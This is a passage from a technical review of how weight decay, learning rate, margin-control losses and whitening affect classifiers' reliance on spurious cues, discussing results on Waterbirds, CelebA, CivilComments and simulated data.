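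In ordinary training on the 4,795 Waterbirds images, each image's share of the total loss weight, a, is 1/4,795. If reweighting gives the four groups equal total weight, the share is 1/224 for each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land.

| Penalty λ | Shortfall made up through noise, ordinary training | Shortfall made up through noise, reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 68% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 31% |
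| 1 | 0.02% | 0.4% |

Reweighting increases the benefit of memorisation, so preventing memorisation takes a stronger penalty. The exact values would differ in a real network, where the noise has a different length.

If the classifier cannot memorise the exceptions, whether it relies on the background or the bird depends on the exceptions' weight in the loss. In ordinary training, the 56 images have about 1% of the total weight, so the classifier can follow the background and misclassify them with little increase in loss. When every group has the same total weight, these images have a quarter of it, and the background no longer predicts the label on average, so the classifier has to use the bird. Preventing memorisation should therefore help a reweighted model, but it may not help an ordinary one, or may even make it worse.

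Bayat and colleagues prove that the difference they found in simulation between data with and without example-specific noise also holds for a linear model as the penalty shrinks to zero. When the cue's scale is large and there are enough noise features, the classifier predicts the cue's label on every new example. The theorem describes the effect of memorisation when the penalty is too weak to prevent it, but does not compare penalty strengths.

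### A higher effective learning rate

Batch normalisation divides a layer's outputs by their standard deviation over the current batch. Doubling the layer's weights doubles both the outputs and their standard deviation, so the normalised signal stays the same. In ResNet50, batch normalisation follows every convolutional layer but not the final classifier. Shrinking the convolutional weights therefore leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so a penalty on them cannot favour one feature over another simply by making the weights smaller.

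It does change how fast the weights move. If halving the weights leaves the loss unchanged, the same small step in weight space now has twice the effect, so the gradient doubles. The weight vector is also half as long, so a step of a given length turns it through twice the angle. Together these make the turn four times as large. With plain gradient descent,

turn per step = step size × gradient at norm one ÷ squared norm

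Without decay, the norm of such a layer can only grow. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, because moving along them does not change the loss, and a perpendicular step always lengthens a vector. The turns then become smaller and smaller. With decay, the norm settles where the shrinkage cancels this growth. For a step size η and a penalty of λ times the squared norm, the turn per step at that point is

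2 × √(ηλ)

The result depends only on the product of the learning rate η and the penalty λ. With η = 0.001, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 increases the turn from 0.04 to 1.1 degrees per step and shortens the approach to this balance from roughly a million steps to roughly a thousand. Under the default penalty, many training runs therefore end long before they reach it.

Raising the penalty in such a network therefore also raises the effective learning rate, even if the nominal learning rate stays the same.

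### How AdamW's decay differs from a penalty in the loss

With the original Adam optimiser, the penalty is part of the loss, so Adam divides the penalty's gradient, 2λ times the weight, by the typical size of that weight's gradient, as it does the rest of the gradient. Suppose two weights both equal 1, their typical gradients are 0.1 and 0.001, and λ is 0.0001. The penalty adds 0.0002 to each gradient. After the division, this shrinks the first weight by about 0.002 times the step size and the second by about 0.2 times the step size, a hundred times as much. AdamW instead multiplies each weight by 1 minus the step size times the decay coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.0002, both weights shrink by 0.0002 times the step size.

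The difference can matter when a cue has a large scale. The gradient on a weight is proportional to the size of its feature, so a penalty inside Adam's gradient tends to shrink the weight on a large cue more slowly than the weight on a small invariant feature. AdamW shrinks both at the same relative rate. In a convex problem such as logistic regression, Adam with a penalty has the same minimum as gradient descent, so the uneven shrinkage affects only the path to it. AdamW approaches a different solution, in which the largest weight is capped as described in the last section.

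A weight decay of 0.1 shrinks weights by different amounts in different papers. With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.00001, it removes one millionth of each weight per step. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, a penalty of 0.1 times the squared norm removes 200 times as much.

### Strong penalties with and without group labels

In the best-known experiments on the strength of the weight decay penalty, published in 2019, Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50 with stochastic gradient descent and raised the penalty from its default of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. They compared ordinary training with group DRO, which uses group labels to train on the worst group. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

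| Dataset and penalty | Ordinary, training set | Ordinary, test set | Group DRO, training set | Group DRO, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 0.0001 | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, 1.0 | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, 0.0001 | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, 0.1 | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |

With the default penalty, ordinary training and group DRO both fit nearly every training image. Group DRO therefore has almost no training errors to correct, and on CelebA it does no better than ordinary training. The strong penalty prevents a perfect fit. Ordinary training then misclassifies most of the worst group, even in the training set, while group DRO fits that group but loses a little average accuracy.

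This pattern would be expected if the penalty works mainly by preventing memorisation. The drop from 60.0% to 21.3% on Waterbirds also suggests that fitting the exceptions had helped the network learn something useful about birds. In the two-feature example, too, adding exceptions moved weight to the invariant feature, even though the classifier fitted them partly through noise. This benefit disappears when the loss, including the penalty, is lower if the exceptions are left misclassified.

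Stopping training after a few epochs gave similar results without a stronger penalty. Worst-group test accuracy was 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA for ordinary training, compared with 86.0% and 88.3% for group DRO. Early stopping also keeps the weights close to their starting values, so these results do not fully separate the effect of memorisation from that of the norm. The stronger penalty does not remove memorisation completely either. In the strongly penalised group DRO model on Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest.

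On CelebA, the strong penalty raised the average test accuracy of ordinary training from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered accuracy on the worst group, blond men. Someone choosing the penalty by average accuracy would therefore have picked the model that did worse on that group.

The comparison between the two training methods is fairly clean because both used the same learning rate, tuned for ordinary training. Comparing penalties is less clean because the effective learning rate in the normalised layers changes with the penalty. The gains also depend on group labels in training, so they are not evidence for weight decay alone.

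### A sweep that isolates the penalty

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues ran a cleaner test on simulated data and Waterbirds. They trained logistic regression on 10,000 random features and varied only the penalty, from 10⁻⁹ to 100. For Waterbirds, they computed the random features from the outputs of a fixed ResNet18 pretrained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet. The logistic regression has no normalised layers, and its penalised loss has a single minimum, so a changed learning rate cannot explain the results.

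- **Ordinary training** had a high worst-group error at every strength.
- **Reweighted training** had its lowest worst-group error at a strong penalty, where the model no longer fitted the whole training set. Its average error was lowest with almost no penalty.
- **Subsampled training** had a reasonably low worst-group error at most strengths.

Subsampling removes most of the incentive to follow the cue before training starts, which would explain why the penalty matters little there.

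When the researchers also varied model size, the penalty had only a modest effect on models too small to fit the training set. If it worked mainly by changing the balance between two features, it should have affected small models too. This is probably the best evidence that strong penalties help reweighted models by limiting memorisation. With a penalty of 10, large models did better than small ones on both datasets, the reverse of the result without a penalty.

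For CelebA, they trained networks at only two weight decay strengths, 0.0001 and 0.1. The stronger penalty again helped large reweighted networks, but a small network still had the lowest worst-group error. They did not run the full sweep because each strength would have needed its own learning rate, a sign of how closely weight decay and learning rate are linked in a network with normalised layers.

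Reweighting and subsampling both use group labels in training. The sweep gives the error at each penalty strength, so its conclusions do not depend on how a single strength was chosen. Choosing the best penalty for a reweighted model, however, would require measuring worst-group error on validation data with group labels.

### Tuning the learning rate and weight decay together

According to Puli and colleagues, Idrissi and colleagues found in 2022 that tuning the learning rate and weight decay improved ordinary training enough to bring it close to Just Train Twice, a method that trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Such tuning normally uses group labels in the validation set. Because it changes both settings, it does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

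Puli and colleagues found similar results on images. When they chose settings by worst-group validation accuracy, ordinary training reached 72.8% on CelebA and 70.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 75.2% and 71.7% for Just Train Twice. On CivilComments, ordinary training still trailed by about ten points, at 60.1% compared with 69.9%.

On CelebA, they fine-tuned ResNet50 with two learning rates, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, and four weight decays from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹. Worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points across the eight combinations and exceeded 60% in only two.

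The best model came from a run with a high learning rate and high weight decay, stopped at epoch 13. Its loss was about 0.4 on both ordinary examples and exceptions, in training and test data. In a run with a lower learning rate, the exceptions had clearly higher losses than the ordinary examples. Puli and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate and strong decay make training unstable, which prevents it from maximising margins. A loss of 0.4 corresponds to a margin of only about 0.7, so the best model was far from the max-margin limit.

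The cause could also be something simpler, such as less memorisation or a higher effective learning rate. Stronger decay produces both, and stopping at epoch 13 limits memorisation further. The two runs that Puli and colleagues compare in detail differ in both learning rate and decay, so we can't tell from them which setting mattered.

The 72.8% is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points over two runs. It depends on group labels as well. When Puli and colleagues chose the settings by validation accuracy averaged over the two classes, without group labels, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 57.5%. Bayat and colleagues also report ordinary training with and without validation group labels:

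| Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puli and colleagues, with group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Puli and colleagues, without | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Bayat and colleagues, with group labels | 47.2% | 72.6% | 69.5% |
| Bayat and colleagues, without | 54.3% | 66.4% | 67.2% |

Bayat and colleagues found the opposite on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was seven points lower when they had better information for choosing a model. Better information should not have that effect, so the two rows of results probably differ in more than the labels. Their main experiments support the idea that networks memorise exceptions, but they compare training methods rather than decay strengths, so they don't support any particular claim about how much decay prevents memorisation.

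The table gives little reason to expect that tuning will fix ordinary training on a new dataset. The one large gain was on CelebA, in one set of runs, with labels that identify the cue.

### A method that uses weight decay to strengthen reliance

Correct-n-Contrast, a method from 2022, first trains a model that depends on the cue, so that its predictions can help identify the exceptions. Puli and colleagues report that the method's published Waterbirds result required unusually strong weight decay in this first stage, as high as 1. This was meant to produce a model that relied on the background as much as possible without overfitting. The first-stage model predicted the background with 94.7% accuracy.

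This agrees with the 21.3% that Sagawa and colleagues measured for ordinary training with the same penalty. On Waterbirds, a strong penalty without reweighting can produce a classifier that follows the background.

When Puli and colleagues used the same learning rate and decay in both stages, Correct-n-Contrast reached only 68.0% on Waterbirds, below ordinary training. Settings that expose the cue well are evidently not good for the final classifier. The comparison does not isolate the effect of decay, because earlier studies had also chosen when to stop the first stage based on worst-group accuracy.

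### Weight decay on the last layer only

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, applied a squared-norm penalty only to the final linear layer of a ResNet50. No normalisation follows that layer, so the penalty changes the scores directly instead of raising the layer's effective learning rate. They compared this penalty with their own method, which penalises the features entering the last layer.

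| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from earlier studies | 70.0% | 97.1% | 45.0% | 94.8% |
| With last-layer decay | 78.9% | 89.7% | 44.8% | 95.8% |

With decay, worst-group accuracy was almost nine points higher than with ordinary training on Waterbirds and no higher on CelebA, but Wen and colleagues took the figures for ordinary training from earlier publications instead of rerunning it. Three other penalties they tried on Waterbirds gave nearly the same result as last-layer decay, with worst-group accuracies of 78.0% to 79.8% and averages of 89.0% to 89.6%. It would be surprising if four different penalties all had the same effect, including a loss of more than seven points in average accuracy. Some other difference between the new runs and the old ones, such as the stopping point or the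 way the average weights the groups, may account for much of the change.

They also stopped training at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. The Waterbirds comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. The CelebA result has the same weakness, but it gives no sign that decay on the last layer helps on that dataset.

This would not be surprising if most memorisation happens in earlier layers. Small weights in the last layer limit the size of the scores, but earlier layers can still produce features that single out individual training images.

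### Decay that mattered more than annotations

Some methods train a network with annotations that mark which parts of each image are irrelevant. A widely used one, "right for the right reasons", adds to the loss a penalty on the model's sensitivity to the marked pixels and an ordinary weight decay term. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) tested how much such methods depend on the annotations.

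They first reduced the share of annotated images and kept every other setting fixed. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed for any of the methods that used weight decay. They therefore suspected that weight decay accounted for much of that accuracy, and varied both the decay and the share of annotated images.

The clearest results are for Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade reveals the digit in training, but the two are unrelated at test time. A network trained without regularisation had a worst-group accuracy of 22.4%. For most of the annotation-based methods, accuracy fell quickly as weight decay moved away from its initial value in either direction, but did not depend on the share of annotated images.

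This experiment shows how decay works more clearly than most because it rules out two other explanations. The patch always matches the label in training, so there are no exceptions to memorise. The network has a single hidden layer and no normalisation, so decay does not raise the effective learning rate in the way described above. The remaining explanation is decay's preference for a small norm. The direction of the effect also fits the ridge formula for a tight cue, although that theory does not cover a network with a hidden layer or a patch in a random position.

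The initial decay was the value used for the best-performing model, so raising or lowering it would probably reduce accuracy somewhat. Changing the decay had a large effect while removing annotations had almost none, which is more informative than the loss itself. Ghitu and colleagues isolated the effect of decay only within annotation-based training. They did not report ordinary training with the same decay, which would have shown how much decay can do alone. Annotations of the patch also give the training procedure more information about the cue than group labels would.

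Adding weight decay made little difference, however, to one of their own methods, which computes a guaranteed bound on the model's sensitivity to the marked pixels. They had tuned this method without decay, and its accuracy collapsed only when there were no annotations. Decay thus matters less when another part of the loss already suppresses the cue effectively.

Results on Decoy DERM, a similar dataset of skin images, were less clear. Accuracy fell slightly with fewer annotations, and decay remained one of the most important settings. Ghitu and colleagues warn that in a network with many parameters, the decay term can become so large that the annotation term no longer affects training. Decay also applies to relevant and irrelevant features alike, so too much of it makes the relevant ones harder to learn.

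In an experiment in the main text, several older methods deteriorated quickly as annotations became scarce, but Ghitu and colleagues had also reduced the weight decay in proportion to the share of annotated images. In the appendix, they held the decay fixed and accuracy was stable, so the weaker decay probably caused much of the deterioration.

### Large learning rates without weight decay

If weight decay can act by raising the effective learning rate, the learning rate should also matter when there is no decay. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues tested this in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, using several image datasets with planted cues. They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks by stochastic gradient descent, with no explicit penalty, until training accuracy reached 100%.

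Raising the learning rate increased accuracy on test data in which the cue was unrelated to the label, for every architecture, until training became unstable. On one set of coloured digits, where the colour contradicted the label in 2.5% of training images, it raised a residual network's accuracy from about 70% to about 90%.

All these networks fitted their exceptions, so the gain did not come from misclassifying them. Barsbey and colleagues propose that early in training, when the network follows the cue, a high learning rate makes its scores grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong about the exceptions. The exceptions then dominate the loss, which pushes the network away from the cue.

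Suppose 2.5% of the examples are exceptions with a margin of −k, and the rest have a margin of k. The exceptions account for 10% of the total logistic loss at k = 1 and 95% at k = 5. Larger scores therefore act much like reweighting, without any group labels. In the experiments, the largest share of the loss that exceptions reached during training was closely related to final test accuracy.

If this account is right, weight decay can strengthen or weaken the effect. In layers before normalisation, it keeps the effective learning rate high, which should strengthen the effect. In the last layer, it keeps the scores small, which makes confident mistakes less likely and should weaken the effect. The net result would depend on the architecture and on which layers the decay applies to.

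Barsbey and colleagues also varied the squared-norm penalty alone, from about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹, on images that join a digit to a CIFAR-10 picture. The picture determines the label, and the digit agrees with it in 90% of training images. In a ResNet18, high learning rates matched or beat the penalty and several other settings on a combination of test accuracy, use of the core feature and robustness to pruning. Adding a penalty to a high learning rate did better still. This comparison isolates the penalty and shows results across the whole range, without using group labels to pick one setting. But in a network with batch normalisation, part of the penalty's effect may come from a higher effective learning rate.

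### Transformers and language models

Barsbey and colleagues also fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image model and the most recent architecture in these experiments, on CelebA and Waterbirds after pretraining on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy again rose with the learning rate, over a range from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ on CelebA. They used AdamW, which multiplies its decay coefficient by the learning rate, so any weight decay would also have been stronger at higher rates. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the learning rate from that of weight decay.

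The evidence for language models is mostly discouraging, and it comes from BERT, which is far smaller than current models. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tested weight decay in BERT on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" are a cue for contradiction. A stronger penalty gave worst-group accuracy similar to or worse than the default of no penalty. Early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, so limiting the fit to the training set did help.

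On CivilComments, Puli and colleagues tuned AdamW's weight decay between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹ and its learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The settings chosen with group labels gave 60.1%, and those chosen without them gave 60.7%. Wen and colleagues left this dataset out of their weight-decay comparison because BERT has its own learning schedule and stronger decay can harm its performance.

Weight decay may have too little time to act in such runs. Puli and colleagues trained for ten epochs with 16 comments per batch, which would be about 280,000 steps even if all 450,000 comments had been in the training set. Over the whole run, AdamW would directly shrink each weight by about a quarter at the highest learning rate and strongest decay, and by about 0.003% at the lowest values of both.

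## Changing the preference: margin control and whitening

Margin control and whitening both remove the advantage that weight decay gives to a cue with large values. Margin control penalises large scores instead of large weights, and whitening rescales the data before training. The two methods are closely related in a linear model, and both fail when the cue is tight and has no exceptions.

### Penalising large scores

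Puli and colleagues designed losses that fall until the margin reaches a target and rise again beyond it. The simplest adds a penalty on the squared score to the logistic loss:

log(1 + exp(−margin)) + λ × score²

With λ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of 1.18, so training pulls every margin towards that value. The loss is 0.41 there, compared with 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 0.95 at a margin of 3.

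A classifier that uses a cue gives ordinary examples larger margins than exceptions. Plain logistic loss can still approach zero, because all the margins can keep growing. With the penalty, both groups can have the target margin only if the cue's contribution disappears or something else cancels it.

In the earlier four-point dataset, the cue is ±10 and is right 90% of the time. The invariant feature alone can put all four points exactly at the target, so the cue gets no weight at any λ. With a penalty on the squared weights instead, the cue overtook the invariant feature at λ = 0.036.

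Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed the squared-score penalty in 2021 under the name spectral decoupling, to stop a quickly learned feature from slowing the learning of others. Puli and colleagues show that this explanation does not cover their linear model, where the penalty works anyway, and they attribute its success to equal margins. They add three losses of their own:

- **Log penalty:** replaces the squared score in the penalty with log(1 + score²), which grows more slowly.
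- **Stitched loss:** follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin and then mirrors it. If the turning point is 1, a margin of 3 has the same loss as a margin of −1.
- **Damped loss:** multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, then applies the logistic loss. It is lowest at a margin of 1.28 times a chosen constant.

### When equal margins rule out the cue

Puli and colleagues prove that equal margins force a classifier to use only the invariant feature in their linear model. The model has a noiseless invariant feature, a cue of ±B and Gaussian noise features. If there are fewer features than training examples and every example has the same positive margin b, then with probability 1 the weights are b on the invariant feature and 0 on everything else.

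To see why, subtract the contributions of the invariant feature and the cue from b. The noise has to supply what is left, which is one fixed amount for all ordinary examples and another for all exceptions. There are more examples than noise weights, so a subset of the examples already determines those weights. The noise in any further example is unrelated to them and has zero probability of supplying exactly the right amount, unless all the noise weights are zero. The two features must then give b on their own in both groups:

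invariant weight + B × cue weight = b

invariant weight − B × cue weight = b

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the cue weight is zero. The second equation exists only if the training set contains an exception. Without an exception, any split of b between the two features would satisfy the first equation.

In the experiment with 300 features, where ordinary training had failed the flipped test, models trained with each of these losses reached essentially perfect accuracy within 5,000 epochs. A two-layer network trained on similar data also reached 100%.

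The theorem does not cover models with more features than examples. Such models can give every example the same margin in many ways, including through the cue and noise. Equal margins therefore don't determine which solution training finds, and in practice this depends partly on weight decay. Puli and colleagues used weight decay in all their image and text experiments, so those results show what margin control adds to it.

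### Results on the benchmarks

In each of the three benchmark datasets, more than three quarters of the examples belong to one class, so pulling all scores towards the same size could lead a network to fit the common class and neglect the rare one. Puli and colleagues therefore set a separate target for each class and replaced score² with (score − target)² in the squared-score penalty. The table gives worst-group accuracy for settings chosen with and without group labels in the validation data.

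| Training | Waterbirds, with | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with | CelebA, without | CivilComments, with | CivilComments, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% | 60.1% | 60.7% |
| Squared-score penalty | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% | 69.9% | 67.8% |
| Log penalty | 78.2% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 74.2% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| Stitched loss | 75.9% | 74.5% | 81.1% | 76.7% | 67.8% | 66.0% |

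With group labels, the best result rises from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 82.8% on CelebA, though with different losses. The results without group labels matter more in practice, since people often don't know what the spurious cue is. Without them, the best loss gains almost ten points on Waterbirds, 19 on CelebA and seven on CivilComments. Just Train Twice, which needs group labels for tuning, fell to 53.3% on CelebA without them.

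These are averages over only two runs, and the 72.8% for ordinary training on CelebA is especially uncertain. Puli and colleagues also tuned margin control over more settings than ordinary training. For the squared-score penalty on images, they searched 12 pairs of class targets on top of the eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay they tried for ordinary training. Even so, every margin-control loss beat ordinary training on every dataset, with and without group labels, which would be unlikely if the gains came only from a wider search.

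Margin control also made the result less sensitive to the strength of weight decay. On CelebA, every margin-control loss exceeded 70% for all eight combinations, while ordinary training exceeded 60% for only two. But the targets and other settings of the loss were tuned with group labels for each combination.

Part of the remaining error on CelebA comes from wrong labels. Puli and colleagues trained a model on a subsample with equal group sizes, which removes the cue, and its worst-group accuracy was 89%. Many of the images it got wrong showed blond people labelled as not blond.

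### The objection from noisy clusters

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that maximising margins cannot be the only cause of reliance on cues, because the reliance can survive when training controls the margins. (NTK, the neural tangent kernel, is a tool for analysing very wide networks.) They study a linear network on data that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water, a large cluster, and waterbirds on land, a small one. With squared loss, the weight along the direction of a cluster's centre has the size

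share × length ÷ (average within-cluster variance + share × length²)

where the share is the cluster's proportion of the data and the length is the distance of its centre from the origin. The formula assumes Gaussian clusters that spread equally in all directions, almost no overlap between the classes, and practically unlimited data. This version also assumes that the centres lie at right angles to one another.

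Suppose each class has one cluster with 45% of all the data and one with 5%, and every centre has length 1.

| Within-cluster variance | Weight for a large cluster | Weight for a small cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 2.5 |

Without variance, the weights would be equal regardless of cluster size. At a variance of 0.1, the classifier misclassifies 2% of new examples from the large clusters and 20% of those from the small ones.

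The connection to margin control is that a strong squared-score penalty turns logistic loss into squared loss. When λ is large, all margins are close to zero, where the logistic loss is nearly a straight line with a slope of −½. The loss plus the penalty is then, up to a constant,

λ × (margin − 1/(4λ))²

This is squared loss with a small target, and changing the target does not change the ratios between the weights. Lim and colleagues prove that the ratios converge to those of squared loss as λ grows. In a test with four clusters in two dimensions, a two-layer ReLU network trained with a penalty strength of 1 had nearly the same boundary as one trained with squared loss.

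This is consistent with the theorem of Puli and colleagues, which requires a noiseless invariant feature. In the cluster model every direction is noisy, and the unequal weights reduce the average error, from 5.7% with equal weights to 3.7% at a variance of 0.1. Nagarajan and colleagues' objection to models with a noisy invariant feature therefore applies here too. Centres at right angles are also an extreme case, because waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land then share no feature, and the large cluster does not help with the small one.

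Margin control looks less promising in tests on photographs. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds with logistic loss, with squared loss, and with logistic loss plus the squared-score penalty. They compared its predictions with the true labels and with a "shortcut label" that counts only waterbirds on water as waterbirds. Under all three losses, the predictions matched the shortcut label on about 83% of test images and the true label on about 82%. The two labels differ only for waterbirds on land, so the network must have misclassified more than half of those. Blond men in CelebA showed the same pattern.

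Puli and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of about 80% on Waterbirds with a penalty of this kind. But Lim and colleagues used a single learning rate and weight decay, and the penalty as they write it pulls all scores towards zero, without separate targets for the two classes. Separate targets and tuning may therefore account for much of the gain on Waterbirds.

### Whitening and its link to equal margins

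Holstege and colleagues whiten the data instead of changing the loss. Whitening centres the features, projects them onto their principal directions, and divides each direction by its standard deviation. For the cue of ±10, it divides one direction by about 10 and the other by 0.6. The penalty then no longer depends on total variance.

After whitening, the squared norm of the weights equals the average squared score over the training set, apart from a factor close to 1. The square of a score is also the square of the margin, since the label is ±1. The max-margin classifier on whitened data therefore solves this problem:

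make the average squared margin as small as possible, with every margin at least 1

If some classifier gives every example a margin of exactly 1, no other classifier can do better. In the noiseless model with more examples than features, only the classifier that uses the invariant feature alone gives every example this margin, so whitening selects it.

The same identity links the two remedies. Holstege and colleagues show that logistic regression with a squared-norm penalty on whitened data is the same as logistic regression on the original data with a squared-score penalty whose targets are zero. Neither method depends on the units of the features, because changing the units changes the weights but not the achievable scores.

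Standardisation, which divides each feature by its own standard deviation, leaves the features correlated, so some combinations of them still have much more variance than others.

### What the whitened classifier converges to

Holstege and colleagues also analyse data in which both features are noisy and noise features outnumber training examples. Before scaling, the invariant feature and the cue have the same within-class variance s, measured separately for ordinary examples and exceptions. The cue is then multiplied by B. If a is 2 × majority share − 1, the weights of the whitened max-margin classifier approach

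invariant weight = (1 + s − a²) ÷ ((1 + s)² − a²)

cue weight = a × s ÷ (B × ((1 + s)² − a²))

as the numbers of examples and noise features grow in a fixed proportion. The theorem assumes equally common classes and at least some exceptions.

Their simulation uses s = 0.01, a majority share of 90% and B = 5. The limits are then 0.973 for the invariant feature's weight and 0.0042 for the cue's. Because the cue has a scale of 5, it contributes 0.021, about 2% as much as the invariant feature. A larger B shrinks the cue's weight in proportion, so the cue's contribution stays the same.

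These limits are also the weights that squared loss gives with unlimited data, so the objection from noisy clusters applies to whitening too. Raising s from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the cue's contribution from 2% to 17% of the invariant feature's. The cue's contribution is still modest because the ordinary examples and the exceptions share the invariant feature here.

At realistic dataset sizes, the cue can contribute more than it does in the limit, because one term in the proof vanishes only as the dataset grows. The simulation had 1,000 examples, about 2,000 noise features and noise vectors of length 20. At those sizes, keeping the term gives contributions of about 0.64 for the invariant feature and 0.28 for the cue, and an accuracy of about 93% on new exceptions. With 100,000 examples and noise of the same length, the contributions would be 0.97 and 0.03.

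The length of the noise vectors matters because, with more features than examples, the whitened classifier gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. Of the classifiers that do this, it has the smallest norm in the original units, so the preference for small weights returns. In the model of Puli and colleagues, each added noise feature makes the noise vectors longer. With whitening, a cue of ±10 therefore still outweighs the invariant feature once there are about 1.46 noise features per example, compared with about 0.75 for ordinary max-margin training.

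Whitening works worst when the numbers of features and examples are nearly equal. Some directions then have almost no variance in the training set, and dividing by their standard deviations magnifies noise. With 1.01 noise features per example, the theorem's limits imply an error of about 17% on new exceptions, compared with almost none at a ratio of 2. Holstege and colleagues therefore use a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the estimated variances before the division, but the adjustment made no statistically significant difference on the benchmarks.

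### Whitening the features of trained networks

Holstege and colleagues whitened the features that enter a network's last layer. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI, then fitted a new last layer by logistic regression with a squared-norm penalty. They chose the penalty strength by accuracy averaged over the classes, so neither the fitting nor the tuning used group labels.

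On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points compared with no preprocessing and by 23.6 points compared with standardisation. It also gave a significant improvement on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. The image results are averages over ten runs, so they are less affected by chance than the margin control results. More recent networks gave similar results, except that standardisation did as well as whitening on CelebA with a vision transformer.

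This is fairly direct evidence that the geometry of the features matters, because each comparison uses the same underlying network. Holstege and colleagues also measured how much each classifier relied on high-variance directions. Whitening strongly reduced this reliance on all three datasets, including MultiNLI, where accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier may need them for the task.

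Standardisation is harder to explain. It also reduced reliance on high-variance directions, yet the two Waterbirds differences imply that it lowered worst-group accuracy by about ten points compared with no preprocessing. Moving weight to lower-variance directions is evidently not enough, since it also matters which features lie along them.

Whitening added less to methods that already counter the cue:

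- **Deep Feature Reweighting** refits the last layer on a group-balanced sample of the validation data. Whitening improved it on Waterbirds, where the smallest validation group had only 13 images.
- **Automatic Feature Reweighting** gives more weight to validation examples that the original network found hard. Whitening improved it on Waterbirds.
- **NeuronTune** removes features that tend to be large when the network makes mistakes. Whitening beat standardisation on Waterbirds but lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

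The other differences in worst-group accuracy were not statistically significant. For most of these combinations, the existing method had reduced the model's reliance on high-variance directions before whitening.

### A tight cue without exceptions

The two-feature example, in which the cue varies little within each class and is never wrong, is a harder test for both remedies. Encouraging equal margins favours the cue here, because a classifier that uses only the cue has nearly equal margins, while one that uses only the invariant feature has margins that differ by a factor of nine.

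| Training | Cue weight ÷ invariant weight | Average squared margin when the smallest margin is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary max-margin | 4.5 | 1.69 |
| Whitened max-margin | cue alone | 1.24 |
| Invariant feature alone | 0 | 30.3 |

The whitened max-margin classifier gives the invariant feature no weight. Adding some would allow a smaller cue weight, but it would also raise the margins of examples that are already easy to classify, which would increase the average squared margin. With the squared-score penalty at λ = 0.1, the ratio is about 64, the same as for unpenalised least squares. Both remedies fail the flipped test completely, as ordinary max-margin training does.

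Whitening can turn a good classifier into a bad one. When the cue is 0.3 times its original size, the ordinary max-margin classifier gets 87% of the flipped test right because using the cue takes a larger weight. Whitening removes all effects of scale, including this one, so accuracy falls to 0%. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that high-variance features are spurious, but in this example the cue has slightly less total variance than the invariant feature.

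Exceptions change the result, but a few may not be enough. The derivation of the whitened limits also works when the two features have different variances. With a cue of scale 1, it gives

cue contribution ÷ invariant contribution = a × invariant variance ÷ (1 − a² + cue variance)

where both variances are again measured separately for ordinary examples and exceptions. For the two-feature example with exceptions added, squared loss and unlimited data give the following results, which a strong squared-score penalty approaches.

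| Share of exceptions | Cue contribution ÷ invariant contribution | Accuracy on a flipped test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 0% |
| 1% | 4.9 | 0% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 83% |
| 25% | 0.14 | 100% |

Max-margin training would do better here if it could not memorise the exceptions, because a single exception at (0.2, −1.1) is enough to remove the cue. Margin control does better when the cue is large, the invariant feature is nearly noiseless, and there are enough exceptions to make the margins unequal.

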